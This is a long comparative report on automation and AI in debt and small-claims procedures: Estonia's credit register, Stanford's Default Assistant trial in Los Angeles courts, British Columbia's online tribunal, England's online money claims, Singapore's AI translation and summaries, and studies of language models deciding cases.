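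A register would turn part of the assessment into arithmetic. Suppose Kristjan earned €1,100 a month when he took out the loan and was already paying €600 a month on four others. Software could find this in seconds and send the claim to a judge. Letting the same software certify a loan as responsible would be much riskier. The lenders Juha criticised already had a simple rule that payments should stay below half of income, and a program could have applied it without error. Juha objected to the rule itself, because the lender has to make sure that the borrower can keep up the payments for the whole term. That also depends on rent, children and job security, which a list of debts doesn't include.

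The credit register became law in early summer 2026. In Raamatupidaja's *Värske register ennetab ülelaenamist*, Martin Länts, who chairs a lenders' working group at the industry association Finance Estonia, said the register should let lenders see what a customer already owes. The lawyer Katri Tomson hoped it would also reduce the courts' workload, because many of these disputes should never reach them. The register cannot do much for people like Kristjan, whose loans predate it.

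At the same time, the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, was considering a wider bill, number 854, to speed up court proceedings. Two committees heard interest groups on its civil-procedure changes on 4 May 2026, and by early June the ministry had proposed 91 amendments. The Riigikogu passed the bill on 17 June by 56 votes to 8. The parliament's summary describes simpler hearings for simple cases and a new court administration, but leaves open whether and how payment orders for consumer loans will resume. The Act also raises court fees in civil cases by an average of 50%, so as long as lenders have to sue, borrowers who lose will pay even more for the judge's check than Virkebau warned.

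## Los Angeles: AI help in reviewing default judgments

Estonian judges could not check consumer loans because lenders did not have to submit the contract. In Los Angeles, the court receives the evidence, but its staff have very little time to read it. California law requires debt buyers to document their claims before they can win by default, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, has to check the documents. Researchers at Stanford built an AI tool called the Default Assistant for this work, and Worledge and colleagues published a controlled test of it in July 2026.

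### Four minutes for 55 pages

Suppose Elena, who lives in Los Angeles, stopped paying her credit card bill. Her bank wrote off the balance and sold the debt to a company, which resold it to a second company that is now suing her for $2,400. Like 94% of defendants in the court's debt cases, Elena does not respond. The company asks for a default judgment, and the request goes to a research attorney, a lawyer who works for the court's judges.

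The attorney has to verify that a file meets more than a dozen legal requirements. These files average about 55 pages, some of them scans. The file must prove the contract, the balance, the date of the last payment, the chain of ownership and Elena's last known address. Someone with personal knowledge of the business records must have signed a sworn declaration. The company also cannot ask for more money than it demanded when it sued.

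The staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests every year. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the attorneys' working hours that each request gets four minutes on average. That comes to 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job.

### What the court missed

To find out how many bad claims got through, the researchers wrote review guidelines with the court's judges and attorneys. Law students then applied them to 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three students reviewed each case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer.

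The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for instance because the four-year limit had passed or no evidence showed who owned the debt. It should have awarded less in 10% and made the creditor correct its papers first in 32%. The researchers had picked 92 of the cases because the creditor had requested a default judgment, whatever the outcome. Six of these had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court refused none of the 92 on those grounds.

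If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments a year. This figure is rough because the 4% rests on seven or eight cases, so the true share could easily be 2% or 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, whereas the 30,000 requests seem to include other creditors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 judgments for an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. They also found that the court should have refused 4%, but put the share it should have reduced at 4%, compared with 10% in the later version.

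A judge might also dispute some of the errors. The earlier version says that failing any requirement "prohibits" a default judgment, but the later one says only that it "influences the judge's decision", so the court may have chosen to overlook some defects. Two students reviewing the same file also disagreed on the date of the last payment about 12% of the time.

An error in this audit means that the papers did not prove the claim. Elena may still owe the full debt even if nobody properly documented its sale. The audit also could not detect that she had already paid a debt if the file was flawless. Even so, it gives Los Angeles an estimate of how often its default judgments are defective, which Germany lacks after more than forty years of automated orders.

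### How the Default Assistant works

The Default Assistant splits each of seven requirements into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of Elena's last payment and whether sworn evidence supports that date. It answers each question in five steps:

1. Text-recognition software converts the PDF files, including scans, into text and preserves the layout of tables.
2. The program stores each page separately, along with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses these numbers to retrieve the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
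3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, picks out the quotes and tables needed for an answer.
4. Ordinary search software looks for each quote in the file. It replaces those it finds with the exact original wording and discards the rest.
5. The language model receives only the surviving quotes and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage on the original page.

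If one of the smaller questions fails, the whole requirement fails. The reviewer still makes the decision.

The fourth step deals with the best-known weakness of language models, inventing sources. It does not stop the model from drawing the wrong conclusion from a real quote or missing a page. Suppose the complaint and the sworn declaration both say that Elena last paid in March 2021, but a bank statement on page 40 shows that she last paid in January 2020. The company sued in May 2024, which is in time if the 2021 date is right but too late if the 2020 date is. If the program does not retrieve page 40, it will recommend "satisfied" and cite genuine sentences from the complaint and the declaration.

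The researchers chose citations because of earlier experiments on how people use AI advice. In those experiments, people tended to accept more wrong recommendations when the AI explained them in its own words, while evidence they could check themselves seemed to help.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly divided the students into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and marked every requirement as satisfied or not. Both groups had the same files, checklist and countdown clock, but only one saw the Default Assistant's recommendations and citations. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group, all of cases they had not used to develop the tool.

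Students who used the assistant got about 94% of requirements right, compared with 88% for those without it, so they made about half as many errors. They were also 26% faster, and both differences were statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues believe their study may be the first in which AI made people both substantially faster and more accurate at a legal task.

The table shows each result without and with the assistant. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of defects in the files that the students found. Precision is the share of the students' rejections that were justified.

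| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Accuracy | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment within four years | 32 | 78% → 88% | 91% → 97% | 41% → 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 68% → 63% | 34% → 57% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 61% → 94% | 46% → 49% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% → 95% | 79% → 86% | 30% → 57% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 88% → 93% | 50% → 50% | 12% → 21% |

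None of the files had a defect in the two remaining requirements, the agreement to the debt and the sworn declaration.

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. The students were suspicious reviewers, and without help more than half of their rejections were wrong on every requirement in the table. With the assistant, the number of sound claims that students wrongly rejected fell from about 35 to about 17 of 193, counting only defects that should have barred judgment.

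The evidence that the tool protects debtors is weaker. Only 11 reviews per group involved a defect that should have barred judgment. Unaided students caught eight of these, and students with the assistant caught nine. The assistant helped much more when the company asked for too much money, raising the number caught from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18. But overall accuracy on this requirement barely changed, because students using the assistant also rejected a few more valid requests.

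The chain-of-ownership result is the most worrying, because both groups missed half of the defects. Checking ownership means following a debt through a series of sales, which takes more reasoning than finding a date. It also matters a great deal to Elena, who could pay one company and then face another that claims to own the same debt. But half of the defects here means only three reviews, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

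The same goes for the apparent drop in detection on the debtor's address, from 13 of 19 to 12. In the earlier version of the study, detection also fell slightly for the balance, but after the team removed some cases from the sample, it rose slightly instead.

The assistant saved the most time where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. They checked the last payment 34% faster with it. They checked the agreement to the debt, which is usually in one place, only 7% faster, and that 7% could be due to chance.

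### When the assistant was wrong

Averaged across the seven requirements, the Default Assistant gave the wrong answer about 7% of the time, or about one wrong answer for every two cases. Students using the assistant caught most of these mistakes, but unaided students got slightly more of the same questions right, so the assistant must have misled some people who would have done better alone. This automation bias appeared across the requirements but affected only a few cases in each, and the benefit from correct recommendations was larger.

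These students were fresh, worked for a few hours and knew they were in a study, whereas a research attorney would use the tool for months. If 4% of files contain a defect that should bar judgment, an attorney who spends four minutes on each file would come across one about every 100 minutes, after approving about 24 files without one. The attorney's attention could easily slip. Vos's worry about a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations applies here too, and Worledge and colleagues accept that over-reliance could grow with long use.

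The attorney will probably find it harder to catch a requirement the program wrongly marks as satisfied than one it wrongly marks as not satisfied. A "not satisfied" mark gives the attorney a reason to look for the missing evidence. When the mark is "satisfied", the attorney clicks on the citation, finds a real sentence and moves on, so Elena's bank statement on page 40 would stay unread.

The students also added little to the assistant's accuracy. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using it did better than the assistant alone on six, but only by one to three percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the seventh, whether the request matched the complaint, the assistant alone scored 93% and students using it scored 91%, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. A court may have good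 reasons to keep a human in charge, but this experiment does not show that this makes the results much more accurate.

### Would it work in the courthouse?

The students were too strict, and the assistant mostly made them less strict. The court's attorneys start from a very different position, since the court granted all 92 requests in the sample. The assistant might make the court stricter, but nobody has tested that yet.

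Students working without AI caught eight of 11 defects that should have barred judgment, whereas the court, also without AI, had caught none of the six in its sample. The students had more time and a written checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that the checklist may have improved accuracy. Students with and without AI all used it, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed. The court could introduce a checklist immediately at almost no cost, and should find out how much that helps before attributing the improvement to the software.

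The court could also hire more people. Reviewing all 30,000 requests at the audit's pace of 14 minutes each would take about 7,000 hours a year, or three and a half full-time jobs instead of one. That seems affordable for a court with nearly 600 judicial officers (the figure is from its joint announcement with Learned Hand, a company whose AI software the court is also trying out). But debt filings are rising, and they may rise faster as debt buyers use AI to prepare them.

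The time savings may not carry over either. Judging by the published averages, students took a little under six minutes per case without the assistant and a little over four with it. The court's attorneys already spend only four minutes, so they might use the tool to do a better job in the same time, which would benefit debtors. If the court instead cut the time to three minutes, it could lose much of the accuracy.

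The model is the easiest of these limits to fix. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. Reviewers would then have less to correct, but they might become less alert. The tool passed one test for bias. When the researchers changed defendants' names in 155 files to suggest a different race or gender, its accuracy shifted by less than one percentage point. They did not test whether addresses or spending patterns affected the recommendations.

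In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), the California judge Karin Schwartz argues that default requests suit this kind of software because much of the review consists of structured questions about documents, dates and amounts. Schwartz also suggests that creditors' lawyers could run a similar check before filing. This could remove many of the technical errors found in the audit, though it would also show debt buyers what their papers need to pass.

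Software can make the rules harder to change. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, meaning statements made outside court. Someone would have to revise and retest the program for each such change. The researchers built the requirements as separate modules to make this easier, but they consider the problem unsolved.

### Testing, but no adoption yet

The court does not appear to have adopted the Default Assistant. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to see how the tool affects the court's review of debt cases. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (August 2026) reported a new grant for up to three years of testing and described the team as "piloting and evaluating" the tool.

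That announcement mainly concerns evictions, about a third of which ended in default judgment in Los Angeles in 2023. The researchers expect the tool to help with these cases too, because staff have to search leases and rent ledgers for the amount owed. But it would need a separate test for evictions, because the experiment covered only debt-buyer files and a tenant who loses by default can lose a home.

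### AI clerks for judges

California courts are also testing AI that drafts rulings, which is grade 2 delegation. In February 2026 the Los Angeles court began a pilot of Learned Hand's software with six civil judges and their research attorneys. The contract costs about $314,000, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), and the pilot should run into early 2027.

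The software summarises long filings, does legal research and drafts tentative rulings, which are a judge's provisional decisions. It can match a judge's style using samples of their writing. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that judges must review and edit each draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. The court mainly wants the software for civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial, so the pilot has little to do with undefended debt claims so far. Riverside County is running a smaller, $10,000 pilot in which seven attorneys mostly use the software to write research memos.

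It is unclear whether the Los Angeles pilot has affected real cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and neither court would say whether the people involved know about it.

Much less is known about how well this software works than about the Default Assistant, although its task is harder. Learned Hand checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites and says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results by May 2026. The Los Angeles court evaluates the software every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks.

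Summaries may not help. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The experiment dates from 2024, so today's models might do better.

Critics worry most that a draft will influence judges before they have formed their own view. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told reporters that a draft from a human clerk has the same effect. An anonymous judge said that even a rejected draft becomes "your reference point". Judges could protect themselves by writing down a provisional view first, but that would require reading the papers, which is the work the software is supposed to save them. The Default Assistant poses less of this risk because it answers narrow questions, such as when Elena last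 paid, and shows where it found each answer.

State rules leave most of these choices to the courts. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), in force since September 2025, a court that allows generative AI must have a policy on its use, and staff must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output. For judges deciding cases, the equivalent is only a recommendation. With four minutes to review 55 pages, reasonable steps might include little more than clicking on the citations.

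The rules also require courts to disclose AI use only when a document for the public consists entirely of AI output. In other cases, judges "should consider" disclosure. A default judgment that an attorney checked with the Default Assistant would probably not meet the requirement, so Elena could have her wages garnished without learning that AI helped review the claim against her.

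## British Columbia, England and Singapore: small-claims procedures online

The procedures in Germany, Estonia and Los Angeles mostly deal with debtors who never answer, but online small-claims services also have to deal with people who do. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Canada's first online tribunal, opened in 2016 and began taking small claims in June 2017, according to its *About the CRT*. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000 and disputes about condominiums, car accidents and a few other matters. More than 99% of participants use its online services, but a human makes every binding decision.

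### From guided questions to a written decision

Suppose Tom refinished Priya's floors in Vancouver and says she still owes him C$1,800. Priya says the varnish peeled within a month. Tom starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. It gives him legal information and template letters, and leads him to the right claim form if he wants to go further. Staff wrote all of this content, and basic, non-generative AI moves people through the questions. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals* lists this as the tribunal's only use of AI in February 2026.

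If Priya responds, she and Tom can first negotiate on a private online platform. If they can't agree, a case manager tries to help them settle, and a tribunal member can turn a settlement into an enforceable order. If they still can't settle, they upload their evidence and arguments, and a member gives a written decision that Tom can enforce like a court order. Members usually decide from this material alone but sometimes hold a video hearing.

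People used the questionnaire for small claims 20,596 times in 2024/25 and filed 5,737 small claims, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal takes the gap as a sign that many people settled their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but the questionnaire is anonymous, so the tribunal can't distinguish them from people who gave up or used it twice.

Putting the procedure online has not made it cheap or kept it fast. The tribunal spent an average of C$2,109 on each dispute it closed in 2024/25, whereas Bavaria's automated payment orders cost about €17 per application. (Small claims cost less than the tribunal's average, but the tribunal can't say how much less.) The median small claim took 42 days in 2019/20 and 198 days in 2024/25. The tribunal's chair, Shelley Lopez, wrote that a claim that needs a final decision can now take about two years (*CRT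 Wait Times and What You Can Do*). She blames a 66% rise in claims since 2022 and a lack of money to hire enough staff. Small claims alone rose by 37% between 2021/22 and 2024/25. The website can accept more claims without more staff, but the later stages need case managers and tribunal members.

### Who settles and who stays silent

The tribunal closed 4,715 small claims in 2024/25:

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
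|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or resolved by consent | 2,196 | 47% |
| Final decision by a member | 1,081 | 23% |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,044 | 22% |
| Tribunal refused to resolve the claim | 249 | 5% |
| Tribunal refused to accept the claim | 145 | 3% |

The first row combines withdrawn claims with recorded agreements, so it may overstate how often negotiation succeeded. The Civil Resolution Tribunal separates the two in its monthly figures. In one month of 2026, claimants withdrew 232 small claims, while only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. The tribunal says many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement. Others may have grown tired of waiting, but the figures don't show how many.

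The share of small claims that ended in default or non-compliance fell from 39% in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. The tribunal links the fall to its efforts to get more people to respond. The share was 35% in the only month of data from 2026, which may be unusual. Defaults still made up about half of the tribunal's binding small-claims decisions in 2024/25, compared with 94% of county court judgments in England and Wales. The bulk debt claims that English courts receive probably explain part of that difference.

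User surveys provide little evidence about people who don't respond. In the tribunal's own survey, 80% of respondents felt the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only about 4% of those invited completed the survey, and 71% of those who did were applicants. Independent research is scarce, and *Civil Revolution* (Sykes, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed only 49 users.

### If Priya does not answer

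Priya generally has 14 days to respond after receiving the claim. If she misses the deadline, Tom can ask for a default decision, the tribunal's version of a default judgment. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is a default decision?* explains that a member reviews his form and usually assumes that she is at fault.

Tom must provide receipts if he claims more than C$50 in expenses, but the instructions don't require the contract or invoice behind a debt. He must submit evidence of the amount, or explain why he has none, only if his claim is not for a debt. A human decides every default, but in a debt case that person may have little more information than the computer in Stuttgart.

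A human can still notice when applicants claim too much. In one default decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the applicants wanted both a refund of the C$1,000 they had paid and delivery of their wedding video. The member wrote in the published reasons that liability was assumed but that "I must still assess the value of the claims". A program that granted every uncontested claim would have awarded both the refund and the video.

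Priya has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the tribunal to cancel it. She must pay a fee, explain why she didn't respond and set out her defence. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What if I don’t agree with a default decision?*, a tribunal member then considers whether she deliberately ignored the claim, whether she acted promptly and whether her defence is at least worth investigating. Clicklaw's *Small Claims Default Order (20:VII)*, part of a legal-advice manual, calls this a generally low bar.

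In 2024/25 members approved 73 of 83 requests to cancel a decision, usually because the respondent had never received the claim. The 73 approvals are equal to about 7% of the year's default and non-compliance decisions in all types of dispute. Between 2019 and 2022 members approved 43% of requests, and the tribunal doesn't explain the change. After a cancellation the case goes back to negotiation or facilitation, so the debt may still be valid. The 7% excludes people who never learned of the decision or were put off by the forms, so the true share of claims that never reached the respondent is probably higher.

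### Eighteen challenges instead of 132

Someone who lost a contested small claim at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal could once set the decision aside simply by filing a notice of objection. The parties could then take the dispute to the Provincial Court. Parties filed notices of objection in 132 small claims in 2019/20, or 15% of those that ended in a final decision, according to the *CRT Annual Report 2019 2020*. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia later repealed this right.

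The remaining route is judicial review, in which the province's Supreme Court examines whether the Civil Resolution Tribunal made a serious error or acted unfairly. An applicant has 60 days to file and must serve papers on the tribunal. In 2024/25 there were 18 applications in small claims, equal to less than 2% of the number of final decisions. This drop is almost no evidence that the decisions have improved, because challenging one has become much harder. The earlier 15% wasn't an error rate either, because a losing party could object simply to get a second chance.

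The tribunal doesn't appear to publish an overturn rate. Its 2024/25 report summarises four court rulings that reviewed its decisions, two overturning them and two upholding them, but the tribunal selected these rulings and only one was a small claim. If the court had overturned six of the 18 decisions challenged, that would be a third of those challenged but only 0.6% of the year's final decisions. Even a complete overturn rate would show only how often the court found a serious fault in the cases that reached it, not how many of the other 1,063 decisions were wrong.

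### Why the tribunal avoids AI

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is digital and has a two-year wait, but its AI committee has concluded that current AI is not reliable enough for legal work. In demonstrations its representatives attended, tightly controlled systems gave wrong answers even when all their input was correct. The tribunal reasons that staff would have to check everything, which would take more time than the AI saved. It also fears looking hypocritical, because it has penalised parties for careless use of AI. Its rules have banned non-existent cases and AI-fabricated evidence since February 2026 (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026* (2026)).

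The argument about checking is weaker than it sounds. In the Los Angeles experiment, students who used an assistant and checked its citations were faster and more accurate than students without one. This controlled test is better evidence than a demonstration, but the students answered narrow questions about documents rather than judging whether a floor was badly varnished. The assistant would also be little help with British Columbia's debt defaults unless claimants had to submit documents for it to read.

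The province's courts are less reluctant and are testing a tool that uses AI to read responses to civil claims and turn them into text for the case system. If the result is accurate enough, the system files the response automatically. Otherwise, it marks the doubtful parts for a clerk. This applies an escalation threshold to paperwork, where mistakes are usually easy to see and correct.

### England: default judgments without a judge

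Online Civil Money Claims, the English equivalent, lets people make and answer money claims on a government website, but it remains part of the county court. The software handles the forms and deadlines and also calculates some repayments. If defendants admit a debt but want to pay in instalments, the rules provide for a repayment "established by the affordability calculation", a formula based on what they can afford. Legal advisers, who are lawyers employed by the court, can also do some work that used to require a judge.

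In England, if the defendant doesn't respond, the claimant asks for judgment and gets it without the court considering the merits, as the housing charity Shelter explains in its guide *Defendant's application to set aside a default judgment*. The Ministry of Justice's rules for the service define entering judgment as "the court makes and records a judgment", without mentioning a judge. British Columbia at least requires a member to look at the form. England's default judgments are closer to Germany's enforcement orders, although in Germany the defendant first gets a separate payment order and can object to it.

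Defendants can ask the court to set the judgment aside. The court must do so if it entered the judgment wrongly, for instance before the deadline had passed. Otherwise the defendant normally needs a real prospect of winning or some other good reason. The law firm Bindmans notes that some people first hear of a claim when the judgment arrives. A typical cause is that the claimant used an old address.

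Nobody seems to publish how many default judgments English courts set aside, or why. The Canadian 7% is not a safe guide because the claims and the rules on delivery are different. English courts entered about 346,000 default judgments between April and June 2026. Even if only 1% involved someone who never received the claim, that would be almost 3,500 people in three months.

### Should AI decide minor claims in England?

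Senior English judges are mostly debating defended claims. Vos's main condition is consent, while Briggs looks at how much is at stake for the people involved. The government's *AI Action Plan for Justice*, published in July 2025, is more cautious and says that AI should support, not replace, human judgment.

Consent is a sensible condition when both sides are present. If Tom and Priya, in England, would rather have an AI decision tomorrow than a hearing in ten months, it's hard to see who is harmed by letting them choose. But the long wait for a hearing makes that choice less free. Businesses could also write consent into their standard terms, where few customers would notice it.

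Consent cannot justify AI decisions about people who don't respond to a claim, since they have agreed to nothing. But the usual objection to AI judges is weaker in their cases, because no judge examines the merits now. A program that read the contract and sent doubtful claims to a human would add a check. Letting the same program reject a defence, however, would deny a human decision to someone who had asked for one. The English debate would be clearer if it treated these as separate proposals.

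### Claims become cheaper to bring

Claimants are already using AI while the courts decide how to use it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. It helps businesses and individuals recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from sending the first reminder letter to preparing for a small-claims trial. In June 2026 it won a £7,000 case.

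Services like this change which debts are worth pursuing. Suppose a plumber is owed £300 and has a 60% chance of recovering it, so the claim is worth £180 on average. If a solicitor charges £400, the plumber will probably write the debt off. If software does the work for £50, suing makes sense. This helps plumbers whose customers simply refuse to pay. Tan et al. see a similar role for generative AI in small consumer claims, where people often can't get legal help.

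A creditor can also profit from weak claims if filing costs almost nothing and most defendants don't respond. AI can help defendants write a response, but only if they open the letter notifying them of the claim.

Claims are rising. County courts in England and Wales received 454,000 claims in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly October to December 2025*, and about 25% more in the second quarter of 2026. Judgments rose by 26% in a year, which Legal Futures reports was a result of the extra claims. No one knows how much of the rise in claims is due to AI. Large creditors already had efficient software for filing in bulk, and British Columbia's claims began to climb before tools like Garfield existed.

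### Singapore: AI that helps the parties

Singapore uses generative AI more freely than British Columbia, but mostly to help people understand their cases. Its Small Claims Tribunals hear disputes of up to S$20,000, mainly between consumers and suppliers, and don't allow lawyers (Rödl & Partner, *Singapore Courts to develop AI program to assist with claims*, 2023). The tribunals received 9,113 cases in 2022.

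In December 2024 the Singapore Judiciary began letting parties scan a code on their notice to read it and the claim form in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. In March 2025 it extended the translations to witness statements and evidence such as emails. It then added a tool, built with the American company Harvey, that summarises the case documents (Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*). The tool became available to the public on 2 December 2025, and its summaries cover both sides' positions, arguments and evidence, according to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025).

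The law firm TSMP's commentary *Judge, AI* describes how Singapore's courts sort AI uses by a traffic-light system. Translation and summaries are green because they only assist, while amber uses need closer human oversight. The Blavatnik School of Government found that in March 2026 no Singapore courts used AI to decide cases or predict outcomes in their proceedings. The courts do have algorithms that estimate the outcome of motor-accident claims, but these seem meant for parties considering a settlement.

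A summary is riskier than its green label indicates if the magistrate relies on it. Suppose Priya's statement mentions in passing that Tom promised to redo the floor, and the summary leaves this out. Priya would probably notice, because she knows what happened, but a magistrate who had read only the summary would not. Giving the parties the same tool is therefore a useful check if they can see the summary the magistrate uses. A mistranslated witness statement is harder to catch, because the person who needs the translation can't read the original.

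The courts do not appear to have published any evaluation of these tools, and there is little research even on the tribunals themselves. *Singapore's Informal Justice Experience* (Ding, 2024) bases its assessment on eight consultation sessions and three hearings, and does not cover the AI tools. The obvious test would be to have bilingual lawyers check a random sample of translations and summaries against the originals.

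### Where automation stops

All three systems automate work that depends on the form of a claim or on undisputed facts. For example, software can check whether a deadline has passed or use a formula to calculate a monthly instalment from an income. All three leave it to a human to decide which of two conflicting accounts is true.

A Singapore case from June 2026 shows why it is difficult to delegate decisions to AI even when the sum is small. A family hired a domestic worker after an employment agency said that she spoke Mandarin. According to The Online Citizen's *Maid agency guilty of unfair practice* (2026), she could barely communicate in it, and the bedridden woman in her care couldn't talk to her. The magistrate held a trial by video and awarded S$1,558.11 in damages. AI could have translated and summarised every document, but someone still had to decide how well the worker spoke Mandarin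 and what the agency had told the family.

The judge Aidan Xu told a Singapore news outlet that human judges would remain important "in deciding who to believe" (Malay Mail (2025)). This argument is weaker in British Columbia, where tribunal members usually decide from written material without seeing the parties. A language model could read the same material. The province's Supreme Court has also held that a dispute about credibility doesn't always require an oral hearing.

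The better reason is that the decision-maker has to notice when the file is incomplete. In 2024 the court set aside a tribunal decision about unauthorised alterations to a condominium. The owner said the president of the building's council had approved them. The court found that the tribunal member had not properly considered whether the disputed approval needed a fuller hearing, and should also have asked about evidence that a previous owner had made some of the changes.

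The extent of this duty depends on the case. That same year the court upheld a C$3,000 order against a contractor over a badly repaired ceiling, although the homeowner had refused to let the contractor's expert inside. The contractor had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection, and the court did not think the tribunal had to suggest one.

Tom and Priya's dispute could depend on a similar gap in the evidence. If Tom says the varnish was sound and Priya sends photographs of it peeling, both may be telling the truth, because the wrong cleaning product can also damage a floor. A careful tribunal member would ask what she cleaned it with. An AI system could ask too, but none of the three small-claims systems appears to have tested whether it would.

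## Experiments in which AI decides whole cases

Researchers have also had language models decide whole disputes and compared the rulings with those of judges, jurors or experts. Most of these experiments used appeals, criminal cases or human rights cases, which are harder to decide than a dispute over an unpaid bill. They were easier in one respect, because the researchers usually gave the model a summary of the facts. The model then did not have to notice that a fact was missing, whereas a tribunal member in Tom and Priya's case would have to notice that someone should ask about the cleaning product.

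### Ninety-nine consumer disputes

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes the experiment closest to small claims. Two 2026 models each acted as a juror in the same 99 disputes. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, so they disagreed in at least 11. Claude's total was closer to the human jurors' result. A company that could name the model in its standard terms would have an obvious reason to choose ChatGPT.

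Updating a model can also change who wins. Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, agreed on 88 of the 99 disputes. If a tribunal with 10,000 similar disputes a year switched versions and the two models disagreed at the same rate, about 1,100 disputes would end differently on identical facts. Some of the 11 disagreements may have been due to chance, since the same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

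Other models may share ChatGPT's lean towards business. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts routinely use. The models' answers broadly followed people's, but varied less and tended to favour companies and the government more. The claimant in a debt case is usually a company, so even a slight lean would repeatedly disadvantage debtors.

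### What counts as a correct ruling

Researchers judge whether a model decided a case correctly in several ways. Some count how often it agrees with jurors or judges, some check whether it applied a clear rule properly, and others ask experts to grade its reasoning. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose a language school's contract lets students cancel only by a letter that arrives before 1 December. Leila's letter arrives on 2 December because she was in hospital, and the school sues her for €480, the price of the next term. She owes the money under the contract as written. Most judges would probably look for a way to release her, perhaps by reading an exception for emergencies into the contract.

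Suppose the court has 100 claims about late cancellations, and 20 of the students have an excuse as good as Leila's. A model that enforces every deadline is 100% accurate when measured against the contract, but 80% accurate when measured against what most judges would do. A model that imitates the judges is 80% accurate by the first measure and 100% accurate by the second. Anyone who reports a single accuracy figure has therefore chosen one of these measures, and with it how cases like Leila's should be decided.

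The models tested so far would mostly have made Leila pay. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. So the court could not solve Leila's problem by telling the model to be fair, because it might then release many of the other 80 students too.

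Earlier experiments found the same rigidity. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in a previous study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Rewording the instructions did not make the model act more like a judge.

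In a later experiment, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner thinks this may be a weakness as well as a strength, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

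For small money claims, the answer to Posner's question is less obvious than he implies. A judge who is kind to a likeable debtor may be harsher to an unlikeable one who owes the same amount. Strictness can also protect debtors. In Los Angeles, court staff often allowed judgments that a strict reader would have refused because the four-year limit had passed or the chain of ownership was missing. Rigid rule-following hurts debtors mainly where the rule is harsh, or where the law allows discretion that the model doesn't exercise.

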